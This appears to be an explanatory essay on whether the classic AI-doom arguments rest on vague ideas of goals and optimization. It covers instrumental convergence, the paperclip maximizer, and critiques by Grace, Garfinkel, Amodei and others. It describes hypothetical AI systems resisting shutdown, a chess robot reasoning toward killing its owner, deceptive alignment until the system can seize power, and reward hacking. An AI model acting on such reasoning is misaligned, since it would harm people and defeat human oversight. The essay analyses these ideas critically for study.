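# Are the classic AI doom arguments built on vague concepts of goals and optimization?

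## What are the classic arguments that advanced AI will be catastrophic?

The classic arguments for AI catastrophe are linked claims about what would happen if people built a machine far more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom worked out most of them between roughly 2000 and 2014. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, formerly known as the Singularity Institute. Omohundro is a computer scientist, and Bostrom is a philosopher, then at Oxford, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case to a wide readership. All three concluded that such a machine, unless its makers took great care over its goals, could take control of the future from humanity and perhaps kill everyone, without any malice toward people.

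In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build an AI system whose abilities roughly match a human's.
2. AI systems soon become far more capable than any human.
3. Such a system has some goal, which it acts to bring about.
4. That goal is probably not what people want.
5. Whatever the goal is, seizing resources and resisting shutdown will usually help to achieve it, so the system does both.
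6. People cannot stop a system so much more capable than they are, and they lose control.

### From human ability to something far beyond it

The classic writers on AI risk assumed the arrival of human-level AI more than they argued for it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) admitted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knew how to build such a machine, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades. They thought the stakes justified preparing anyway.

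The argument that AI would then improve rapidly goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a 1965 passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

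Yudkowsky recast this as a question about a multiplier, using a nuclear reactor as an analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies away if each neutron yields fewer than one successor on average and grows exponentially if it yields more than one. The first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplier of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The corresponding question for AI is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Capability compounds if these returns hold up, but progress fizzles out if they shrink quickly.

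Yudkowsky leaned toward large returns. He pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. An AI could also rewrite its own low-level machinery, which no human has been able to do. He conceded that nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate the multiplier.

*General intelligence* is one of two terms now in dispute that enter the argument here. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, used it for the ability to handle a very wide range of mental tasks, which separates humans from chimpanzees and mice. He distinguished it from IQ, which he thought measured tiny differences among humans, who are all enormously clever compared with other animals. The argument's conclusion depends on this breadth, because a machine that excelled only at mathematics would have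 no obvious way to overpower anyone, whereas one that excelled at everything humans do with their brains could persuade, plan and invent weapons.

The other is *optimization power*, which Yudkowsky defined in 2013 as the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering of preferences. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, steered the board toward positions it classed as wins while Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection also has optimization power, because it produces DNA with unusually high reproductive fitness. Intelligence, in his account, is optimization that works efficiently across many domains. This definition let Yudkowsky discuss machines with nothing like a human mind. It also means that calling a system powerful in this sense already assumes a ranking of outcomes and that the system pushes toward the high-ranked ones.

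### A goal, and a function to maximize

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper grouped the case under four theses about agents and minds, which he assumed have preferences. None of the theses is that AI systems will have goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, defined a system as intelligent if it attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applied whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

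Bostrom distinguished *final goals*, which an agent seeks for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it seeks as a means to something else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, found no definition of "final goal" there but considered the idea simple enough. The concept is still important to the argument, because someone who knows that a machine is very capable can predict little about what it will do without also knowing its goals.

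Omohundro also expected AI systems to come close to being *utility maximizers*. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and a utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro argued that any other pattern of choice leaves an agent open to pointless losses. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro thought a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find such flaws and fix them when the repair didn't take too many resources.

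The argument's severity comes from treating the AI as a utility maximizer. A program that merely tends to play chess might play when someone sets up a board and otherwise sit idle, but a utility maximizer scores every available action on the same scale, including actions its designers never considered.

### Why the goal would probably not be ours

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the *orthogonality thesis* its standard form, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have the highest degree of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis challenges the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is good and then do it. Bostrom argued that even if there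 are moral truths that motivate every fully rational being, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

This thesis concerns what is possible. It does not show that bad goals are likely, and Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that it does not mean one can easily give a superintelligence any goal one likes. He and Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect bad goals. Bostrom thought a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than anything resembling human values. Yudkowsky held that human values contain so much independent detail that no short instruction, such as "make humans happy", could capture them.

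Yudkowsky once sent the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered version of the argument and asked which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements under the orthogonality heading too "jargony" for him to know whether he agreed.

### Why most goals lead to the same behavior

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His example was a robot that only plays chess. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it, and that resisting has a one in ten chance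 of success. Resisting then yields 100 expected wins and submitting yields none, so a robot that maximizes wins will resist. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro added that a utility function that counts only chess doesn't penalize murder, so if the robot believes its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggested an inner urge, and spoke instead of instrumental reasons. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring better cognition, better technology and more resources. He qualified each of these, noting for example that new technology takes time and effort, and that an agent may gain little by expanding into territory rivals already hold. The thesis also has exceptions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,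 mentioned the goal of turning oneself off, though he thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems. Later researchers tried to prove the thesis mathematically.

The best-known illustration, the paperclip maximizer, combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence. It is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but they are made of atoms that could become paperclips. Yudkowsky used the example in 2013 to argue that such minds are possible. He reasoned that if a system can correctly answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action would produce, connecting it to something that carries out the best action creates a capable agent with a pointless goal. Bostrom added a variant to show that a modest target could also be unsafe. A machine whose goal is only 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources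 to keep checking that it really had 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry dates the example to about 2003. It records Yudkowsky's later statement that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Many readers instead take the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which someone asks for paperclips and the AI makes them.

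The last step, loss of control, follows from conflict over scarce resources. Yudkowsky and Salamon's group wrote in 2010 that humans need resources to survive that an AI may have other uses for, and that a superintelligence could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. They also expected an unsafe system to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, since people would otherwise destroy it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), adds that AI systems might also gain power without greater intelligence, either because many copies cooperate to seize it or because people hand it over to systems they find useful.

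### How engineers make today's systems

Most of these texts predate the method behind current AI. Engineers now start with a neural network, a mathematical function containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. *Training* is the automatic adjustment of those numbers. In one common kind, the network guesses the next word in a passage, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task and receives a *reward*, a score for how well it did, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more common. The product is a rule that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers call it a *policy*, and it takes in a situation and gives out an action, or a probability for each possible action.

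Choosing a reward is therefore different from installing a goal. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game with in-game points as its reward. It steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race, because the engineers had rewarded the wrong thing. In another case the reward was sound, but a system that had to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters.

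Omohundro's chess robot differs from a trained network. He thought it critical that a self-improving system represent its utility function explicitly and protect it from change, though he allowed that the first systems might have goals buried somewhere in their code. In 2010, Yudkowsky's group hoped that programmers could obtain strong guarantees about an AI's motivations, much as they can inspect Deep Blue's program and see that it searches for winning positions. A trained network has no line of code that anyone could point to as its utility function, so a writer who speaks of its goal has to decide whether the word means the reward, a regularity in the network's behavior, or something encoded in the numbers adjusted during training. The first two can differ, as they did in the shield-collecting system. The older terms need reinterpreting before anyone can tell whether the premises that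 use them are true of a trained network.

The change of method does not clearly favor either side. In 2006, Yudkowsky had already compared early faith in trained neural networks to alchemy. He also described one way disaster could happen, in which people gradually accumulate working algorithms without understanding how the whole system functions. Many people worry about training for much the same reason.

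Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts studies the future of AI, challenged one of Yudkowsky's arguments in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that leaving a single component out of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future built on them. Grace wrote that people make this kind of mistake when they write down values from memory, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Her comparison is good evidence that training can capture a complicated pattern, but weaker evidence that a system which has captured human values would act on them.

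### Pessimists and concerned critics

The early papers were more cautious than their reputation suggests. In 2010, Yudkowsky's group said its job was not to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and his 2013 summary concluded only that much depends on whether people solve the design problems in time. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are the leading *pessimists*, people who think catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like the present ones. Bales and colleagues call the pessimists a small but vocal contingent.

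Other researchers, the *concerned critics*, take the danger seriously without sharing that confidence. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is certain or very likely. Many who hold this view think a modest probability is reason enough to act. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Bales and colleagues cite, estimated in 2022 that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was more than 10 percent.

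Both camps think a highly capable machine could have goals hostile to human interests, and both want people to work on preventing that. Grace also accepts that a true utility maximizer would, for many utility functions, have reason to control nearly everything. But she argues that economic demand and training may well make AI systems goal-directed in some looser sense, and that nobody has shown this looser sense is enough for the argument to work.

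## What exactly do the critics say is underspecified?

Grace's objection that a loose kind of goal-directedness may not be enough is part of a wider complaint about the vague terms in the classic arguments. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised it before her. He gave a talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" at an effective altruism conference in 2018, and the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him two years later. In their introduction to the interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) wrote that he thinks the arguments often rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimisation power or general intelligence or goals" and on toy thought experiments, and that he doubts these are strong evidence.

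Garfinkel worried that donors had given millions of dollars and many people had changed careers because of arguments that hardly anyone had set out in full, apart from Bostrom in his book and Yudkowsky in his essays. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but those consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. He also thought the toy examples overstated how hard it is to state human preferences precisely. Anticipating Grace's point about faces, he noted that engineers can train systems to fly helicopters, although nobody can write exact rules for doing so.

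A concept can be fuzzy in several ways, some more damaging to an argument than others. A word may change its meaning between premises, which is equivocation and can make an argument invalid even if each premise is true. A word may instead have one meaning with unclear boundaries, like "tall". Or it may name something that comes in degrees, with the degree the argument requires left unstated. Garfinkel mostly objects to unclear boundaries, while Grace raises all three problems.

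### One word in two premises

Grace suspects an equivocation on the word "goal-directed", which appears both in the claim that advanced AI systems will probably be goal-directed and in the claim that goal-directed systems with the wrong goals would be disastrous. The second claim is plausible for utility maximizers, which could come into conflict even when their goals look compatible. She imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

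People support the first claim with three arguments, and Grace asks what kind of system each would lead us to expect. One is economic, since businesses will pay for a system that can achieve a given objective. But if utility maximizers are as hard to control as the pessimists think, buyers have a reason to avoid them. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Another argument is that training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended. She doesn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces, and guessed in 2022 that it was closer to a bundle of reflexes.

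The remaining argument is Omohundro's, that a system will repair its own inconsistent preferences. Grace agrees that this is pressure toward utility maximization in particular, but she doubts that every repair helps. Her example is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks repairs like this are probably rarer than ones that work.

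Some invented numbers show how much the double meaning could matter. Suppose 95 percent of advanced systems have goals in a weak sense, meaning that they tend to bring about some outcome. Suppose also that 90 percent of systems with strong goals, those that act like utility maximizers, try to seize power. Someone who uses "has goals" for both will multiply the two figures and conclude that about 86 percent of systems try to seize power. But suppose that only 30 percent of systems have strong goals, and that those with merely weak goals try to seize power 5 percent of the time:

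| Kind of system (invented figures) | Share of all systems | Chance of trying to seize power | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goals | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Weak goals only | 65% | 5% | about 3% |
| No goals | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The total is about 30 percent. Both of the original figures are still correct, so checking each premise separately would not have exposed the mistake. A defender could defend the higher estimate by showing either that strong goals will be common or that weak goals are dangerous too. For example, if systems with weak goals tried to seize power 80 percent of the time, the total would be 79 percent.

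Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals in some sense, their goals differ from those of humanity, and they seek power, yet few people expect them to destroy the world. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, or are not smart enough or coherent enough. Grace accepts that these may be good replies, but says the defender should then write the relevant condition into the argument. The test is a stronger objection to the premises about goals than to the argument as a whole, since the classic writers had in mind a machine far more capable than any organization.

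### A reply that uses only the weak sense

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) tried to rebuild the argument with a single meaning of "goal-directed" that leaves out utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, whatever goes on inside it. They argue that people will build such systems because people want to achieve things. If an AI only suggests plans and a person carries them out, Jenner and Treutlein count the AI and the person together as the goal-directed system.

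In their version, the danger comes from how difficult the objective is. They agree that a system can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently fails to achieve must, almost by definition, find methods that people have not found, and they think most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make objectives harder. One of Grace's examples is an AI that tries to make the Democratic Party win an election. Very effective advertising might be enough at first, but once the other party has a similar system, the AI has to beat that system too.

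This removes the equivocation, because every step now uses the same weak sense. The argument then depends on the claim about routes, which has its own gaps. Even if most ways of curing all disease involve seizing resources, a system might be built to look for ways that don't. Garfinkel similarly objects to predicting what a technology will be like by counting its possible designs. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe routes should exist, but say that nobody yet knows how to build systems that keep to them when the objective is hard enough. They note that training already produces unintended side effects, which they expect to become more dangerous as objectives demand more capability.

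Jenner and Treutlein also admit that their belief about which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous rests on fuzzy intuitions, not a crisp quantitative argument. The argument also fails if engineers can keep finding and fixing problems as they appear until AI systems can take over safety research. Jenner and Treutlein think this will probably break down sooner, either because people don't notice that things are going badly or because methods that worked suddenly stop working. They conclude that without big advances in safety techniques, catastrophe will probably come eventually, but they don't say when.

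### Blurred edges

Grace lists "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" as vague terms. She adds that the usual argument seems to treat control as zero-sum, so that one party's gain is another's loss, and she doubts that this is right. Vague terms do no harm to an argument whose cases are far from borderline, just as a seven-foot man is tall even though no exact height makes a person tall. Grace guesses that people could clarify these terms without endangering the argument. But she worries that they might find otherwise, as happened with the "population bomb", when a compelling abstract case for a disaster did not fit reality well enough to come true.

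The blurry boundary of human-level AI that concerned Garfinkel affects the outcome. The classic story starts when people build a machine roughly as capable as a human, but there may be no particular day when that happens. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel described generality as a matter of degree, so the range of tasks a system can perform may widen a little each year. How far ahead it plans and how independently it acts may also increase gradually. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already do most things much better, and the world may be full of other systems that are better than people at some things.

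If so, the warnings come earlier. Garfinkel expected people to see relatively competent AI systems fail in less catastrophic ways before any system could destroy the world. He did not think this solved the problem. People have long known about climate change and still handle it badly, but he thinks they are much better off than if they had woken up one day to find the climate transformed. Many classic scenarios involve a huge jump in a single system's abilities, which would leave no time for such lessons. Because "human-level" is vague, it is easy to assume a jump without arguing for one.

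### Missing amounts

Most of the gaps Grace lists are quantities that nobody has specified. A rock is safe and, on the pessimists' account, a utility maximizer is deadly, so disaster must become likely at some level of goal-directedness between the two. Even if there is pressure on AI systems to become more goal-directed, nobody has shown where that level is or how quickly the pressure would push a given system toward it. The speed matters because reaching that level in a century would be a different problem from reaching it in a year.

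She raises the same question about values. Pessimists give reasons to expect some gap between the values an AI learns and the values people wanted it to have. But humans' values differ too, and someone who accepts a future shaped by other people's values already tolerates some gap. She argues that the important question is whether the AI's gap is small enough, and nobody knows how small it would have to be. She allows that the gap could be enormous if training accidentally produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its makers' values.

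Jenner and Treutlein reply with a simple mathematical example in which small differences between how people and an AI score outcomes are harmless. Suppose that people and the AI each give every possible outcome a score, that their scores never differ by more than 1 point, and that the AI brings about the outcome it scores highest. By people's scores, that outcome can be at most 2 points worse than the best one, because the AI may overrate its favorite by up to 1 point and underrate the people's favorite by up to 1 point.

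They worry that some of the differences will be large. An AI might match human scores almost perfectly in situations people easily understand, where training can correct it, but be badly wrong in situations they don't. An optimizer that searches widely for the outcome it scores highest could then find one where the error is huge. So "close to human values" can mean close across all possible outcomes or close on the ones people have checked. Only the first guarantees a good result, and it is hard to see how ordinary testing could establish it.

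The argument also doesn't specify how hard it would be to take over the world. Grace agrees that controlling the universe would help her with goals such as finding good romance if it took no effort, but it would be so hard that she never considers it. Taking over may be much easier for an AI, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one. Yudkowsky's multiplier for self-improvement is similarly unspecified, since a feedback loop, such as people using technology to make better technology, can run slowly.

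None of these gaps shows that the missing numbers are unlikely to have dangerous values. Someone who doesn't know those numbers has no more reason to be confident of safety than of disaster.

### Does Amodei attack a straw man?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers of AI that includes the most prominent recent version of the critics' charge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

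In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei restates the pessimists' argument that training will teach AI models to seek power. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power, or to reason about each task in a way that leads it to do so, and carries the habit into the real world. Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. After more than a decade of building AI systems, he thinks people who don't build them badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

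He also says the argument contains many hidden assumptions. The one he describes is that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way, choosing actions purely for their predicted results. He says Anthropic's research has found models to be far more psychologically complex. They first learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its means from the end alone.

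This complaint is close to a charge of equivocation on the word "goal". When developers train a model on many goals, a goal is a task that somebody sets. For a takeover to follow, the model must have a goal in another sense, an aim that governs everything it does. Amodei mentions in a footnote that the simple story contains other assumptions, but he does not list them, so his own charge is also incomplete.

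Several people accused him of misrepresenting his opponents. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage about a single narrow goal a clear straw man. He quoted Yudkowsky, who said he had talked about a machine with one goal only because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples, giant clocks and a hundred other things would add up the value of them all, and the result for humanity would be the same.

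A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On The Adolescence of Technology* thought the accusation was false. Suppose a machine values both paperclips and staples, but the value of extra paperclips levels off sooner. Once it has made enough paperclips, it will turn nearly everything else into staples. A machine with many goals can therefore still behave as though it had one narrow goal, which is what Amodei described. The commenter thought Amodei's main error was to call the narrow focus a hidden assumption, when the pessimists have argued carefully for it as a conclusion.

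The reader is right that a machine with many wants can still be single-minded. But the example, like Yudkowsky's reply, assumes a machine that adds up the value of every outcome and acts on the total. Anthropic's findings about personas are a reason to ask whether trained models work that way, and giving the machine more wants doesn't answer that question.

Zvi replies that power is useful for any goal that does not directly conflict with having it, and that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that growing more powerful is good. That may be true, but it leaves open how much power such an agent would seek and what it would sacrifice to get it. An agent that gains power only within its rules is much less alarming than Omohundro's chess robot. Zvi also predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over" its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as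 he thinks people do when they become good enough at a particular skill. Amodei gives this some support by saying that models become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable. Neither gives any reason to think that this process must end in something close to a utility maximizer.

Harlan Stewart, whom Zvi also quotes, objected that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. He thinks a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world, rather than wait for definitive proof that it will. This is a strong point about what companies ought to do, especially since Amodei runs one, but it does not make the pessimists' prediction any more certain.

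### Why the critics still worry

None of these critics thinks the danger is imaginary. Lempel and colleagues report that Garfinkel supports the continued growth of AI safety research and considers work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He thinks such work could plausibly help and that few people do it. But he would not urge people already doing other valuable work to switch until the arguments had been worked out much better. Grace concluded that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

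Amodei rejects that argument and offers his own. He argues that AI models already develop strange and unwanted behaviors for many reasons, and that some fraction of these will be coherent and persistent, and some fraction will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually on the scale of humanity. For example, a model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, decide that people deserve extermination for killing animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He denies that first principles make disaster inevitable, or even probable, but calls it a real risk that is "not trivial to address".

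His argument is underspecified too, because he doesn't say how large either fraction is. That matters less to him than it does to the pessimists. His case for precautions needs only a small share of a great many powerful systems to be at risk of turning destructive. Anyone who says that catastrophe is nearly certain has to show that the fractions are large or that a single failure would be enough to cause it.

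## What does "optimization power" measure?

Garfinkel's list of fuzzy concepts begins with optimization power, but Yudkowsky had already proposed a formula for it in his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*. The formula measures how small a target a process hits. It requires a list of the possible outcomes, a ranking of them from best to worst, and a way of counting them.

### A score in bits

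Take the outcome that happened, count the outcomes at least as good as that one (including itself), and divide by the total number of outcomes. Then express the fraction in bits:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Each halving of the fraction adds one bit to the score. Suppose a robot arm could leave a cup in any of 1,024 places, all equally likely if the arm moved at random. The arm's owner has ranked the places from best to worst. If the cup ends up in the fourth-best place, four places are at least as good, counting that one, so the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Halving 1 eight times gives 1/256, so the score is 8 bits.

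| Place achieved | Fraction at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 4th best | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| 32nd best | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| 512th best | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1 | 0 bits |

The score measures how surprised someone should be by the result if they thought nothing was steering the cup. Luck alone would match an 8-bit result once in 256 tries. Yudkowsky noted that matching Shakespeare by randomly rearranging a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries, which puts a Shakespeare play above 40 bits.

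Yudkowsky did not equate high optimization power in a single domain with intelligence. He admitted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and thought of it as a standard to approximate, like perfect reasoning with probabilities.

### What the observer has to choose

The ranking comes from whoever does the calculation. Suppose a rock rolling down a hillside could have stopped in any of 1,024 spots. If someone ranks the spot where it stopped above all the others, the rock scores 10 bits, the most that anything could score. (The same trick works with utility functions.)

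Yudkowsky recognized that any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if some mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answered that describing something as a mind with wishes is justified only if it shortens the description of what people observe. Naming a rock's position among 1,024 spots takes 10 bits, and so does describing a ranking with that spot on top, so attributing wishes to the rock saves nothing. But someone who knows that a strong chess program plays to win can predict how hundreds of games will end from that one short statement. Yudkowsky added that there must be no better description that leaves wishes out. For example, if a coin always lands heads, people can describe its behavior without saying that it wants to land heads.

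This excludes the rock, but it makes the answer depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to describe them as optimizing anything. This barely weakens the argument about AI, because there humans are the ones trying to predict a system they can't follow step by step.

The score also depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose the robot's owner decides that the 1,020 places worse than the one achieved differ only in trivial ways, and sorts them into 60 groups. The list now has 64 outcomes, four of them at least as good as the one achieved, and the score drops from 8 bits to 4 although the cup hasn't moved. A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Measuring Optimization Power*. Someone looking for the shortest program that reproduces the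 human genome could search all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten, and searching the larger set is probably no harder. But by Yudkowsky's formula, the larger set raises the score of the same solution by about 72 billion bits.

Weighting each outcome by its probability solves the regrouping problem, because a group then counts for as much as its members did together. But someone has to choose a baseline for what would have happened without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed formulas, builds this baseline into the definition, so 2 bits means the default chance of doing this well was one in four. A commenter on the review compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. If the default chance is one in four in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert (invented figures), getting the same taco counts as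 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The commenter thought that finding the right default was "the entire problem".

For an AI system, the baseline could be random behavior, what people would achieve without it, or a world that already contains many similar systems. The same system might score very high against the first baseline and very low against the last.

Even after someone has settled all these choices, the score is a poor guide to danger. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. A fair coin would land tails half the time anyway, so the AI cannot score more than 1 bit. But it might still vaporize the coin and then surround the sun with solar collectors to power an endless check that nobody had tricked it.

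At the other extreme, a reader considered writing 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of harmless code can do it. Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be very hard for something that had to try strings at random. His reply defends the score as a measure of improbability, but it doesn't show that a high score indicates a threat.

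### Bostrom's optimization power is effort

Bostrom used the same phrase in *Superintelligence* for something else. Grace summarized his model for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Here optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. If both double, the growth rate doesn't change.

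Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. After a point he called the crossover, he expected the system to do most of the work of improving itself. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if its effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall, for example because a new AI could quickly read the whole internet. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he couldn't exclude decades.

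Grace labeled the equation "true by definition". No observation could refute it, because nobody can measure recalcitrance apart from the growth that a given effort produces. For example, she looked at renewable energy, where funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, and saw surprisingly little effect on several indicators of progress. A defender of the equation could say that recalcitrance had risen.

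The prediction of rapid growth therefore comes from separate premises about how effort and recalcitrance will change, some of which Grace had to supply herself. One premise is that the ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays high until the crossover. She found the case too qualitative to show that AI would behave differently from other technologies, which also attract more effort when they look promising. Her example of weak feedback was Google. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their time on searches and the company makes searching 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

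### Which steps need which sense

The classic argument relies on Bostrom's sense of optimization power to get from human-level AI to something far more capable, because that step depends on how much work goes into improving the system and how much that work improves it. The step where people lose control relies on Yudkowsky's sense, because it concerns whose preferred outcome comes about.

Even if companies apply huge optimization power to a system, in the sense of effort, the system won't necessarily be able to steer the world. The effort can produce little, as the money for renewable energy may have done, or it can produce a narrow skill. A system that is good at steering also doesn't necessarily put effort into improving AI. Deep Blue steered chess games better than almost any human but did no work on improving itself. A system good at steering starts Bostrom's feedback loop only if it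 is good at AI research.

Optimization effort is easy to confuse with the power to steer outcomes. A commenter who reread *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years". A defender of the classic argument can avoid this mistake by adding the premises that effort on AI produces broad abilities and that these abilities include AI research. Evidence can support or undermine both premises, and they are easy to overlook when one phrase covers both effort and steering.

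Yudkowsky's score requires a ranking of outcomes, but Bostrom's equation doesn't require the system that is getting smarter to have one. Showing that intelligence will grow quickly therefore doesn't establish that the resulting system will have a goal, which needs a separate argument.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must also continue to do so when something disturbs it along the way.

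His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, measures the error, and repeatedly shifts the guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it works its way back to 1.414. Most computer code would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (The program's recovery has limits, since overwriting the guess with −5 sends it to −1.414, whose square is also two.) A team building a house also recovers from interference. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

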